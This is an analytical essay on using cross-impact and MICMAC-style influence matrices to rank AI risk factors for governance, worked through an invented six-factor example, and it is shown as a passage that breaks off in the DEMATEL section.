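# Influence and dependence mapping of AI risk factors: can it find where governance should intervene?

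## Why map AI risk factors against one another

Influence and dependence mapping is a way of studying systems in which many factors affect one another. A panel, usually of experts, lists the important factors and judges how strongly each one acts on each of the others. An analyst puts these judgements in a square table and adds them up to give each factor an influence score, which measures how much it affects the others, and a dependence score, which measures how much they affect it. Planners have used the technique to study energy, supply chains and industrial change, and researchers have proposed closely related methods for AI risks.

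A government has limited money, staff and political capital, so it cannot act on everything that affects AI risk. If it knew which factor the others depend on, it could start there. However, a high influence score is a much less certain sign of such a factor than the arithmetic makes it seem.

### Six factors and a loop

An invented example with six factors shows the problem. The strengths of the links between the factors are illustrative, not measurements of the real AI industry.

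| Factor | What it covers | What a rise means |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Processing power for training and running AI systems: specialised chips, data centres and the electricity they use | Developers can train larger models or run more copies of them |
| Talent | People with the skills for advanced AI research and engineering | More of these people work in the field |
| Regulation | Binding rules on AI developers, with the means to enforce them | Stricter rules or firmer enforcement |
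| Alignment progress | How well researchers can make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and check that they do | More reliable methods for both |
| Competitive pressure | How strongly companies and states feel they must keep pace with rivals | Delay costs a developer more |
| Capability | What the most advanced AI systems can do | Systems complete harder or longer tasks |

Suppose one company releases a much more capable model. Rivals stand to lose customers and investors, so competitive pressure rises. They bring their training runs forward and spend more on chips and data centres, which raises compute. The extra compute goes into the next generation of models, and capability rises again.

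A panel that rated the six factors one at a time would miss this. If asked how much compute matters, one expert might consider only how chips improve models. Another might follow the effect around the loop and give a much higher rating, because each gain in capability brings in more money for chips. Both answers would be valid because the question doesn't specify how far to follow the chain. Separate ratings also couldn't show that capability is both a cause and a result.

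Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, describes a version of this loop that involves both companies and governments. Companies speed up deployment to stay ahead and may cut corners on safety. Governments put public money into AI for national security reasons, which strengthens the commercial race. Kilian also includes regulation, saying that American restrictions on chip sales to China set off a black market in advanced chips and sped up China's own chip manufacturing. A map with one arrow from regulation to compute, marked "reduces", would leave out both effects.

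### Structural risk

Researchers call risks of this sort structural. The idea goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). *Thinking About Risks From AI* criticizes the usual division of AI risks into misuse, where a person does harm with a system, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to also ask how AI changes the environment in which people compete, and how that environment changes the decisions people make about AI.

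Zwetsloot and Dafoe's clearest example is the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineering might have helped, but so might different incentives, which an inquiry that stopped at the vision system would have missed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such accidents to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

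Later definitions are tighter. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts a harm as structural if it arises from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. The paper's strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment. According to the paper, structural risks often each need their own remedy, and this is often a new norm or institution, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. That leaves much of the work to governments, which are also the natural users of a map of the system.

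Kilian sorts structural risks by where they start. Some start in society, as when a race leads a company to release a model before testing it properly. Others start with the technology, as when recommendation algorithms alter what voters believe. In a third group, the main danger is the feedback between society and technology. Kilian admits that this sorting is something of a chicken-and-egg problem. In the six-factor example, for instance, any of the three factors in the loop could count as the start.

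Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They compare AI developers with the organisations behind the *Challenger* shuttle loss, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and conclude that the same organisational dynamics are at work however capable the systems are. All three cases ended in disaster, so the comparison cannot show how often similar pressures occur without causing one.

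*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that the category of structural risk has vague boundaries if it means risks in which structural causes are especially important. Some researchers go further and hold that most AI risks are structural. If they are right, nearly anything could qualify, and the label doesn't help a panel decide what to put on its list.

### Where the methods came from

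The methods all began outside AI. In 1956, Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, began developing what became system dynamics, the computer simulation of accumulating quantities and the feedback between them. A biography from INFORMS, the operations research society, traces his early work to discussions with staff at General Electric. In 1961 he published *Industrial Dynamics*, which *Fons et origo* (Lane, 2022) treats as the founding work of the field. Forrester extended the method to cities in 1969 and, from 1970, to the world economy and its resources with the Club of Rome.

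*Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971) argued that government programmes often bring ineffective or harmful results because social systems do not respond as people expect. Most of the policies people choose make little difference. A few points in the system are highly sensitive, but they are seldom where people look, and people who find one may push it in the wrong direction. The systems analyst Donella Meadows gives the example of subsidised low-income housing. In Forrester's urban model, having less of it left the city better off, including its poorer residents, but national policy at the time was to build much more. Much of the appeal of influence maps is the hope of finding such sensitive points without building a simulation.

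Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised cross-impact analysis in 1966 and first applied it in *Future*, a game that the Kaiser Aluminum company gave away as a promotion. As Gordon (1994) describes in *Cross-Impact Method*, each card carried a possible event and its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how much it raised or lowered the chances of other events. Players could also "invest" in an event they favoured, and sometimes the best move was to invest instead in an event one or two steps earlier that would make the favoured one more likely. This strategy already involved looking for an intervention point upstream of the outcome.

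In 1968 Gordon and a colleague programmed the method at the University of California, Los Angeles, so that a computer could play the game many times and count how often each event occurred. Later versions asked experts for conditional probabilities, which can be checked for consistency with their other estimates. If one event has a 50% chance and another has a 60% chance, both must occur in at least 10 and at most 50 out of 100 imagined futures. The probability of the first event, given that the second happens, must therefore lie between 10/60 and 50/60, or about 17% and 83%. An expert who answers 5% must revise that answer or one of the earlier estimates. Gordon counts what experts learn from such corrections among the main benefits of the exercise.

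In the 1970s, French planners adapted the matrix into a method called MICMAC, whose French name means roughly "cross-impact matrix multiplication applied to a ranking". They belonged to a school known as *la prospective*, which treats the future as open and uses analysis to prepare choices about it. An early application of MICMAC was to nuclear energy. Each entry in its matrix scores how strongly one standing factor, such as the supply of skilled workers, acts on another, rather than giving the probability of an event. Scores are easier to collect than conditional probabilities, but the rules of probability can't be used to check them for coherence, so a panel that gives compute's effect on capability a 3 has no arithmetic test to show that it should have been a 1.

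MICMAC has since spread far beyond its first users. Balouli (2026), in *MICMAC in Prospective and Foresight Studies*, searched Scopus for the phrase "micmac analysis" and found 921 English-language journal articles from 2016 to 2025, with the yearly count rising from 26 to 197. Only 8.5% of them used MICMAC alone. Another 52.9% paired it with interpretive structural modelling (ISM), which arranges factors in levels according to which ones influence which others, directly or indirectly. The share rises to about 84% when papers that added a third technique to that pair are included. The dominant subjects are now supply chains, sustainability and barriers to new technology, and the vocabulary of foresight has become marginal.

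These figures are rough. The paper gives the average number of citations per article as 23.07 in one place and 33.79 in another, and a search on that exact English phrase probably misses work in the French tradition, which tends to use the term "structural analysis". The pairing with ISM is popular, but both methods normally use the same panel's judgements, so their agreement does not corroborate the results as agreement between two separate bodies of evidence would.

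### Proposals for AI risk management

In 2023, the main argument for borrowing risk assessment methods from other industries was that AI companies lagged behind them. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten such methods for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or beats humans across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They recommended causal mapping, in which a group lists events, clusters them, draws arrows between them and then looks for central events and feedback loops. They thought it particularly helpful for understanding competitive dynamics. A company could map the effects of submitting to external audits, including how rivals would respond and whether the auditors should publish their findings. One map they cite shows a loop in which ineffective regulation reduces support for further regulation.

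Koessler and Schuett used a weaker word for cross-impact analysis, "encouraged". A company could use it before releasing a model to estimate how the release would change the chances of rival launches, new funding rounds and new competitors. But the work can take months, and its simulations concentrate on the most likely scenarios, which is a drawback when the concern is a rare catastrophe. Koessler and Schuett also looked for empirical studies of the method's accuracy and found none, although it was by then more than half a century old.

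Attention has since moved to risk modelling. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines this as laying out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, together with estimating how likely and how severe each path is. The paper treats a model's capabilities as a source of risk and an input to the modelling, so a list of benchmark scores alone is not a risk assessment. Regulation is another reason for the interest, since the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to model systemic risks.

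*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on which kind of model suits which AI risk. Existing approaches handle feedback poorly. A standard Bayesian network, one of the leading candidates, links variables by conditional probabilities, but its arrows cannot form a loop. To represent the loop from capability through competitive pressure and compute back to capability, an analyst would have to cut it or extend the network, whereas an influence matrix can include the loop unchanged.

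This advantage is real but limited. Jackson and colleagues mainly study paths to particular harms, such as the stages of an AI-assisted cyberattack, while an influence map covers broad conditions far upstream of those harms. In both approaches, the number of pairs to assess grows quickly, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten. An influence matrix needs a score in each direction, so even the six-factor example needs 30 judgements. Testing is a worse problem for both, because the catastrophes in question have not happened and nobody can compare the models with a record of outcomes, as insurers do with floods.

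Kilian comes closest to proposing a map of the whole system. The plan is to draw causal loop diagrams, build an index of structural risk, and feed the index into simulations. The index would combine measures of AI's spread, its integration into business and defence, policy, and society's dependence on AI. Kilian regards this kind of mapping as crucial to finding leverage points, where a feasible action would change the outcome substantially.

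### Two rival answers

One argument for mapping AI risk factors against one another is that the maps reveal places to intervene. Zwetsloot and Dafoe reason that the causal chain behind a harm is often much longer than it looks, and a longer chain offers more places to break it. An official who worried only about capability might think only of rules for finished models. A map of the feedback loop lets the official also consider the supply of chips, or an agreement among rivals under which each loses less by waiting.

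The other answer is that the maps only restate the panel's own framing in numbers. Gordon, who helped to invent the method, warned that any influence left off the list drops out of the study completely. Suppose the panel in the example had never thought of competitive pressure. Unless somebody scored a direct link from capability to compute, the loop would disappear from the map, and compute would look like an outside force that drives the system but is not affected by it. The government would then receive different advice even though nothing in the world had changed. Kilian concedes that measuring structural risk always involves qualitative judgement and stand-in variables, but maintains that such imprecise measures can still inform policy.

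If the maps find real intervention points, a ranking should hold up when a different panel scores the factors or the list of factors is reasonably revised, and acting on a high-scoring factor should change the outcome. If the maps mostly reflect how the exercise was framed, the ranking will change with the panel or the list. A stable ranking would not prove that the intervention points are real, because experts who share a mistaken view of the AI industry can still agree closely.

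## Scoring influence and dependence in a matrix

Judging how stable a ranking is requires knowing how a panel produces it. The usual procedure goes back to Michel Godet, who gave MICMAC its final form. *Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*, by Arcade, Godet and colleagues, describes the procedure step by step.

### From a list of factors to a filled table

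The panel first agrees on the system's boundaries, then lists everything that characterises the system, including outside conditions. Arcade and colleagues advise panels to be as exhaustive as possible and to interview outside experts, who may think of factors the members would miss. The panel then merges, splits or drops entries until the list is reasonably even. The final list should normally contain no more than 80 entries.

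The group also writes a glossary that records each factor's agreed definition, the problems it raises, its past and possible future trend, and any break in that trend that people expect, hope for or fear. Without a glossary, one expert might score "regulation" as the number of laws passed and another as the number of inspections. The group can revise the glossary until the end of the study, because arguments about the scores can show that a definition needs more work.

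Each factor then gets one row and one column in a square table, the influence matrix. The panel goes through each row and scores how strongly that factor directly influences each of the others, using 1 for weak, 2 for average and 3 for strong. It can also mark an influence as "potential". A cell with no direct influence stays empty and counts as 0.

The diagonal, where a factor would act on itself, also stays empty by convention. If capable models help to build their successors, the matrix therefore has no place to record the effect of capability on itself. The panel could record this effect only by splitting capability into two factors, which would change other scores as well.

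Scoring a list of 70 factors means answering a question about each of 70 × 69 = 4,830 ordered pairs. Arcade and colleagues see this as a strength, since a less systematic discussion would skip many of the questions. The scoring is done in a seminar, ideally with no more than 12 people, as part of a study that may last three to six months. They allow two or three days for the seminar, which at eight hours a day leaves 12 to 18 seconds a question. The pace is similar in a smaller exercise described in the University of Sussex's online guide, *Influence Matrix*, which allows 3 to 3.5 hours for a table of 28 factors, or 14 to 17 seconds for each of its 756 pairs.

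Most pairs need little thought. In the experience of Arcade and colleagues, a satisfactory matrix has about 20% of its cells filled. Even if a panel dismissed the other 80% instantly, it would have only 60 to 90 seconds for each of the roughly 970 remaining pairs.

Arcade and colleagues warn panels about three mistakes:

- **Two-way links.** A panel that wants to score A on B and also B on A should prefer whichever link is more direct or more operational, and keep both only as a last resort.
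- **Mediated links.** If A affects B through another factor on the list, the panel should leave the cell from A to B empty.
- **Common causes.** Two factors may rise together only because something else drives both. When AI companies race, they buy more chips and hire more researchers. Someone who saw compute and talent growing side by side might wrongly score one as a cause of the other.

### The six-factor matrix

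In the invented example, each row shows what a factor does to the factors in the columns.

| Acts on → | Compute | Talent | Regulation | Alignment progress | Competitive pressure | Capability | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Talent | 0 | – | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Regulation | 2 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Alignment progress | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 0 | 1 | 2 |
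| Competitive pressure | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | – | 0 | 5 |
| Capability | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Dependence score | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 27 |

The link from capability to competitive pressure, scored 3, is part of the loop described earlier. The link from talent to alignment progress is also scored 3, which reflects the view that alignment research depends mainly on having people who can do it. The scores measure how strongly one factor affects another, not whether it raises or lowers the other factor. Regulation and competitive pressure both score 2 for their effect on compute, although regulation may reduce it and competitive pressure may raise it.

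If $a_{ij}$ is the score of factor *i* on factor *j*, the influence score of *i* is the sum of its row, $I_i = \sum_j a_{ij}$, and the dependence score of *j* is the sum of its column, $D_j = \sum_i a_{ij}$. Compute's influence is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. Its dependence is 2 + 2 = 4, from regulation and competitive pressure. Every entry counts once in a row and once in a column, so both sets of scores add up to 27 and have the same mean, 27/6 = 4.5. Adding the entries treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, but *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (2026) states that expert ratings of this kind do not formally have equal steps.

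The analyst then plots each factor by its two scores and divides the plot into four. With the lines at the mean, the example comes out like this:

| Class | Influence | Dependence | Factors (influence, dependence) | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | High | Low | Compute (5, 4), talent (5, 1) | Determinant, active, independent |
| Relay | High | High | Competitive pressure (5, 5), capability (6, 6) | Critical, linkage |
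| Dependent | Low | High | Regulation (4, 5), alignment progress (2, 6) | Result, passive |
| Autonomous | Low | Low | None | Excluded, buffer |

The names for these categories vary by tradition. *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (2025), which applies MICMAC to reasons for building AI ethically, uses "independent" for drivers and "linkage" for relays. An "independent" factor influences other factors but is little affected by them.

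Compute and talent fall in the same class, although talent is far from the dividing line and compute is half a point from it. Dividing influence by dependence shows this difference, giving a ratio of 5 for talent and 1.25 for compute. Cole, Allen and colleagues (2006), in *Understanding Whole-of-System Sustainability in the Motueka Catchment*, used this ratio in an exercise with residents and scientists from a river catchment in New Zealand. They also multiplied the two scores to separate factors with many strong links in both directions from factors with few. Capability has the highest product, at 36, and talent the lowest, at 5.

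### How Godet's school reads the classes

Arcade and colleagues, who developed the method, consider drivers the most crucial elements of a system, but say they matter for action to the extent that somebody can control them. Many drivers are outside conditions that shape the system but that nothing inside it can change, so they act mostly as inertia. Arcade and colleagues therefore don't assume that a driver is a leverage point. In the example, only competitive pressure acts on talent, and only weakly. Talent could be a good place to start or a background condition that a government has to put up with, and the scores are the same in both cases.

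Relays are unstable because any action on one affects other factors, which may in turn strengthen or cancel the action's original effect. If a government slowed capability, the loop through competitive pressure and compute would slow it further. But slower progress would also weaken the case for regulation, and looser rules could let compute grow again. Arcade and colleagues expect powerful actors to fight over the relays near the diagonal of the plot, where influence and dependence are about equal. Both relays in the example lie exactly on the diagonal.

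Dependent factors are results, which respond to drivers and relays. Alignment progress fits this description well enough, with a dependence of 6 and an influence of only 2. Regulation, also classed as dependent, fits it badly, because governments set the rules and a planner wouldn't expect to find them among the outputs. Its dependence score shows that capability, competitive pressure and alignment progress all influence it, but doesn't measure whether regulation works when a government decides to use it. The method doesn't have to produce this result, since participants' scores in the Motueka exercise put policy and regulatory interventions among the factors driving change.

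Analysts disagree most about the autonomous class, the factors with low sums for both influence and dependence. Arcade and colleagues describe these factors as largely out of line with the system, although those with more influence than dependence can serve as "secondary levers" to support a main policy. Frederic Vester, who led the team that developed a similar matrix for studying cities in the 1970s, saw them as buffers that absorb change. The French analyst Pierre-Frédéric Ténière-Buchot thought of them mainly as topics for speeches. Since the same low sums can support all three readings, most of the meaning comes from the analyst.

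Arcade and colleagues describe a fifth type, "regulating" variables, which lie near the centre of the plot and can act as minor levers, minor objectives or minor stakes at different times. Compute, regulation and competitive pressure all lie half a point from both dividing lines, so half of the six factors could reasonably go into this group. Only talent, alignment progress and capability would then clearly belong to one of the other four types.

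The shape of the plot also indicates how stable the system is. Arcade and colleagues consider a system fairly stable when the points lie along the two axes in an L, meaning that people can anticipate how it will respond to a change in the drivers. Points along the diagonal indicate an unstable system, and four of the six factors here are within one point of the diagonal. A policymaker should therefore be less confident about the effects of acting on compute, even though compute counts as a driver.

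Arcade and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the results of such a study confirm what the group already thought. They regard this as a kind of validation, though it is weak because the same people supplied the scores. They see most of the added value in the other 20%, the results that surprise participants and need a closer look.

### Does compute act on alignment progress directly?

The table gives compute a direct influence of 1 on alignment progress. The argument for this score is that researchers with more chips can run more safety experiments, even on existing models. One objection is that compute affects alignment mainly by producing more capable models, which may be better research assistants but may also be harder to check. The table already includes that indirect effect in the cells from compute to capability and from capability to alignment progress.

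Panula-Ontto's *Probabilistic Logics in Foresight* defines a direct influence as one with no intermediate factor in the model. Whether an influence is direct therefore depends partly on which factors the panel lists. If the panel added "computing time reserved for safety research" as a seventh factor, the link from compute to alignment progress would run through it, and the direct score might fall to 0 even if nothing in the AI industry had changed.

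A useful test is to imagine changing compute while everything else on the list stays fixed. If alignment progress would still change, the link is direct. The test supports keeping the 1, since extra experiments don't require a more capable model. But the panel has to imagine developers getting many more chips while their best systems stay the same, which experts will find hard to do in 15 seconds.

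This choice changes how compute is classified. Without that single point, compute's influence falls to 4, the total to 26 and the mean to 4.33. Compute then scores 4 on both influence and dependence, below the mean on each, which makes it autonomous. It has moved from the class that Godet's school considers most crucial to the class it considers out of line with the system.

An example with only six factors exaggerates this fragility. With 70 factors and 20% of the cells filled, a row has about 14 links. If they average 2 points each, the influence score is about 28, and a one-point change matters only for a factor very near the line. However, a panel that misunderstands "direct" will probably make the same mistake in many cells, and those errors may not cancel out. Factors whose effects spread widely through other factors would be scored too high.

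The rule about two-way links stops panels from scoring every correlation twice, but it also removes short feedback loops, and feedback was one of the main reasons for drawing the map. In the example, 16 of the 30 cells contain a score, far above the usual 20%, and four pairs of factors act on each other. Arcade and colleagues do expect denser links among closely related factors, but a strict panel might still delete the weaker link in the two pairs with unequal scores. That would remove the effects of compute and regulation on competitive pressure. The mean would drop to 4.17, competitive pressure would become a driver at (5, 3), and compute would again become autonomous.

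### Over what period does a score apply?

A single score doesn't specify the period it covers, although an influence can change over time. The American chip restrictions that Kilian describes could reduce China's supply of compute in the first year but increase it over ten years, as China's own chip industry grows. A panel asked for one number must choose a year or combine the two effects.

The time horizon can change how factors are classified. New researchers need time before they produce results, so a panel considering only the next 12 months might lower the score for talent's effect on alignment progress from 3 to 1. The mean would then be 4.17. Talent, at (3, 1), would change from driver to autonomous, and alignment progress, at (2, 4), would change from dependent to autonomous. Experts who agreed on every fact would therefore produce different maps for a minister planning for a decade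 and one planning for a single budget.

Cross-impact balance is a related method in which experts score how each possible state of one factor favours or hinders each state of another. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (Zhao, 2023) proposes a separate matrix for each period, all with the same factors, so a cell may be empty in one period and filled in the next. This is the clearest solution, but three periods would increase the number of questions from 4,830 to 14,490. *Enhancing Scenario Technique by Time-Variant Impacts* (Gräßler and Scholle, 2016) keeps a single set of links and gives each a curve, described by its shape and the time the effect takes to arrive.

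Arcade and colleagues were sceptical of such refinements. They thought that models with signs, delays and curves needed information that was too hard to get and became unmanageable beyond about 20 factors. They also argued, fairly, that these models are poor at explaining changes in the network of influences itself. But a single undated matrix can't show such changes at all, so its use depends on their assumption that the structure of a system "remains quite permanent". That assumption is risky for AI over ten years, because export rules, new chip factories and models that help with research can all create or remove links.

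### Is a 3 large, likely or fast?

Arcade and colleagues define a 3 only as "strong", but Vester was more exact. On his scale, a 3 means that a weak change in one factor causes a strong change in another, a 2 means the changes are about equal, and a 1 means that a strong change causes only a weak one. A 0 means that even a strong change has almost no effect. The score therefore measures how sensitive one factor is to another, regardless of how much either is currently changing.

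The two definitions can lead to very different scores. Suppose that each further step in capability requires several times as much compute as the last. An expert who thinks of everything that chips have made possible would call compute's effect on capability "strong" and score it 3. On Vester's scale it should score 1, because a large change in compute produces only a modest change in capability. With a score of 1, compute falls to (3, 4) and becomes autonomous, while capability moves to (6, 4) and becomes a driver instead of a relay.

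Vester's definition is better for choosing an intervention because it concerns the effect of a given change. But there is no common unit for comparing a "weak change" in regulation with a "weak change" in the number of researchers, so the panel still has to decide which changes count as equal.

Adding levels to the scale does not settle what the scores mean. In the Motueka exercise, the group scored from 0 to 5, with 1 for weak, 3 for average and 5 for strong. Cole and colleagues found that finer scales kept the same ranking of factors but changed the distances between them. That is reassuring if only the ranking matters, but the four classes also depend on distances from the mean, so a factor near the boundary between classes could change class while keeping its rank.

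Probability is another source of confusion. The Sussex guide tells users to ask how the row event would affect the probability of the column event, but then presents Vester's scale, which measures the size of a change. An enforceable agreement among rivals might greatly reduce competitive pressure, but an expert may doubt that it would ever come into force. One panellist could therefore score the size of the effect as 3 while another scores its likelihood as 1, and the average of 2 would describe neither opinion.

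The "potential" grade partly solves this problem because a panel can use it for a link that doesn't exist yet. The analyst must still decide what number it stands for before adding up the row. If the effect of regulation on competitive pressure rose from 1 to 3, regulation would have an influence of 6, above the mean of 4.83, and would become a relay.

In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had a language model play five experts on Germany's energy transition, using cross-impact balance. For each cell of the matrix, the simulated panel agreed on a score from −3 to +3 and a confidence level from 1 to 5. Ross and Ross then generated many versions of the matrix, varying each score more where confidence was low. The standard deviation was 0.2 points at the highest confidence level and 1.5 at the lowest, and it grew by half between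 2025 and 2050. With a normal distribution, a score of 3 at the lowest confidence level would fall below 2 in about a quarter of the versions.

Scoring confidence separately from strength distinguishes a strong effect from a well-supported one. Confidence in a score is not quite the same as the probability that the effect will occur, since an expert can be very sure that an effect is unlikely. Neither number records how quickly an effect occurs. A new export rule might affect chip sales within months, while a new doctoral programme might take five years to affect alignment research, yet both effects could be scored 3 with high confidence.

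## Indirect influence: three methods, one matrix

A row sum counts only direct influence. In the six-factor example, the panel gave compute a 0 for its influence on regulation, because buying chips does not in itself change any rule. But more chips lead to more capable systems, which lead governments to write rules. Analysts use MICMAC, ISM and a third method, DEMATEL, to work out such indirect influence from the matrix the panel has already filled in. Their results for the six factors differ, mainly for talent, because each method makes a different assumption about long chains of influence.

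### What multiplying the matrix does

In MICMAC, the analyst multiplies the influence matrix, $A$, by itself. Each entry of the result is $(A^2)_{ij} = \sum_k a_{ik} a_{kj}$. For every factor *k* that could stand between *i* and *j*, the analyst multiplies the score for *i*'s influence on *k* by the score for *k*'s influence on *j*, then adds up the products.

Suppose first that the matrix contains only 0s and 1s. Each product is then 1 if both links exist and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of two-step chains from *i* to *j*. A three-step chain is a two-step chain with one more link, so multiplying by $A$ again counts the three-step chains, and $A^n$ counts the chains of length *n*.

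Compute influences regulation in two steps by three routes, through alignment progress, competitive pressure and capability. If each direct influence were scored only as 0 or 1, the matrix entry for these two-step routes would be 3. With the panel's actual scores, it is 1×1 + 1×2 + 3×2 = 9, and the route through capability contributes 6 of the 9.

This 9 is harder to interpret than the 3. Caldas and Perestrelo (1998), in *Instruments d'analyse pour la méthode des scénarios*, object that once scores run from 0 to 3, the entries no longer count chains and have no other clear meaning. They also object to how multiplication treats weak links. A chain with scores of 1, 3 and 3 comes to 9, but one with scores of 2, 2 and 2 comes to only 8. They would expect the weakest link to limit the strength of the whole chain, so the first chain would count for at most 1 and the second for 2. They accept that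 a weak influence may sometimes grow along a chain, but not that it generally does.

### Why the ranking settles

To rank the factors, the analyst adds up each row of the multiplied matrix, just as with direct scores. A quicker way to get a factor's score at each new length is to multiply the previous score of each factor it acts on by the strength of the link, then add the results. Talent acts on alignment progress with a strength of 3 and on capability with a strength of 2. Their direct scores are 2 and 6, so talent's two-step score is 3×2 + 2×6 = 18. The two-step scores of alignment progress and capability are 10 and 25, so talent's three-step score is 3×10 + 2×25 = 80.

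| Factor | Direct | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 6 | 25 | 113 | 514 | 2,302 |
| Compute | 5 | 25 | 108 | 483 | 2,200 |
| Competitive pressure | 5 | 23 | 102 | 462 | 2,038 |
| Regulation | 4 | 17 | 83 | 360 | 1,624 |
| Talent | 5 | 18 | 80 | 352 | 1,616 |
| Alignment progress | 2 | 10 | 42 | 196 | 874 |

From three steps onwards, the order stays the same. The numbers grow about 4.5-fold with each step, but the proportions between them hardly change. With capability set at 100, they approach 95 for compute, 90 for competitive pressure, 71 for regulation, 70 for talent and 38 for alignment progress. These fixed proportions are called the leading eigenvector of the matrix, and the growth factor, here 4.49, is its eigenvalue. This is like judging people's influence by how influential their listeners are, judging the listeners in the same way,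 and repeating until the results stop changing.

The proportions don't depend on the starting scores. Repeated multiplication would produce the same proportions whether the analyst started every factor at 1 or started talent at 1,000. So as the analyst takes more steps, a factor's direct score matters less and its position in the network matters more.

Arcade and colleagues report that rankings generally become stable by a length of four or five, which is why the MICMAC software never goes beyond the ninth power. Rankings settle sooner when the matrix has more links, according to Broussolle's *Prévision et prospective* (1980), a set of reading notes on the method written for a study of farming in Brittany. This is consistent with the six-factor example, where more than half the cells contain a score and the rankings settle quickly.

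The ranking does not always settle. It is certain to if every factor can reach every other and the lengths of the loops have no common divisor above 1. The example meets both conditions, since it has a loop of two steps (compute and competitive pressure) and one of three (compute, capability and competitive pressure). Caldas and Perestrelo give a small example where the ranking never settles, because one factor leads at every even power and another at every odd power. If a network has no loops, its chains have a maximum length, so at higher powers all the scores are zero and the factors cannot be ranked.

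No new information enters after the panel finishes scoring, so a settled ranking is not a finding that has survived repeated testing, though it can look like one. A matrix filled in at random would usually produce a settled ranking too, if it had enough links.

### Talent drops to fifth

Talent tied for second with compute and competitive pressure on direct scores, but it is fifth in the three-step ranking. More than half of its direct score came from the 3 it received for influence on alignment progress, a factor that has little influence on the others. Regulation had a lower direct score than talent, but it acts on compute and competitive pressure, which both feed back into the most densely connected part of the network.

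The large drop in rank comes from a small difference in scores. Regulation leads talent by 83 to 80 at three steps, by half a per cent at five, and by about 1% in the long run. Panels can hesitate between a 1 and a 2, so these gaps shouldn't be given much weight. The order depends on one score that was open to dispute, the 1 for compute's direct influence on alignment progress. Without it, talent leads regulation by 80 to 77 at three steps, ties with it at four, and then stays ahead by a few per cent.

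Arcade and colleagues describe another way to add up the chains, which counts every chain of up to *n* steps instead of only those with exactly *n*. On this count, regulation leads talent by 104 to 103 at three steps.

The columns change as well. At three steps, the average score is 88 for both influence and dependence. Compute, at (108, 110), moves from driver to relay because the factors that act on it are themselves heavily influenced. Talent, at (80, 27), moves from driver to autonomous. Alignment progress, at (42, 83), also becomes autonomous. It was joint first for dependence on direct scores, but half of that dependence came from talent, and few chains lead into talent. Capability's dependence equals the average of 88, so its class depends on how the analyst treats ties.

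These changes would matter more to a government than the ranks do. The direct map shows talent as an input that drives the system, but the indirect map, built from the same 30 judgements, puts it among the factors that Godet's school regards as having little connection to the system.

Some of the rise in other factors' scores may be an artefact. Caldas and Perestrelo show that MICMAC inflates the scores of factors in small loops. In one of their examples, two factors connected only to each other score higher than a factor at the head of a long branching chain. The six-factor example has no isolated loop, but a chain can go back and forth between compute and competitive pressure, and each return trip adds to both their scores.

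### ISM: everything reaches everything

Interpretive structural modelling (ISM) first reduces each score to a yes or no on whether one factor influences another. For each factor, the analyst then follows the links to find every factor it can reach, through a chain of any length, and every factor that can reach it. A factor goes on the top level if everything it can reach can also reach it. The analyst removes the top level and repeats the test on the remaining factors until none are left. The finished diagram has the outcomes at the top and the root causes at the bottom.

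The six-factor matrix contains one circuit that passes through every factor:

compute → capability → competitive pressure → talent → alignment progress → regulation → compute

Every factor on this circuit can reach every other factor. All six therefore pass the test in the first round and go on the same level, so the diagram has no hierarchy. Studies that combine ISM with MICMAC often use this same reachability table to plot the four classes, and all six factors would land on a single point in that plot.

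Arcade and colleagues describe a similar procedure for drawing a hierarchy and meet the same obstacle. They get around it by merging the factors in each loop into one "macro variable" and arranging those in levels. They concede that the result is of little interest if most of the factors end up in one group. Here the macro variable would contain the whole system, so a minister would not learn which factors depend on which.

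The tie is as fragile as talent's fifth place. Only one link leads into talent, from competitive pressure, and the panel scored it 1. If the panel had left that cell empty, nothing could reach talent, and ISM would place it alone at the bottom as the root cause of the other five. The same happens if the analyst counts only scores of 2 or 3 as links. In either case, ISM would lead to almost the opposite advice from MICMAC.

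ISM does not account for the length or strength of a chain of influence. For example, talent affects alignment progress directly, through a link of strength 3, while competitive pressure affects it through talent, by a link of strength 1 followed by that same link of strength 3. Both effects have the same entry in the reachability table.

### DEMATEL: longer chains count for less

DEMATEL, short for Decision-Making Trial and Evaluation Laboratory, includes chains of every length but gives the longer ones less weight. The analyst first divides every score by the largest row sum, which in the example is capability's 6. If $X$ is the resulting matrix, total influence is

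$$T = X + X^2 + X^3 + \dots = X(I - X)^{-1}$$

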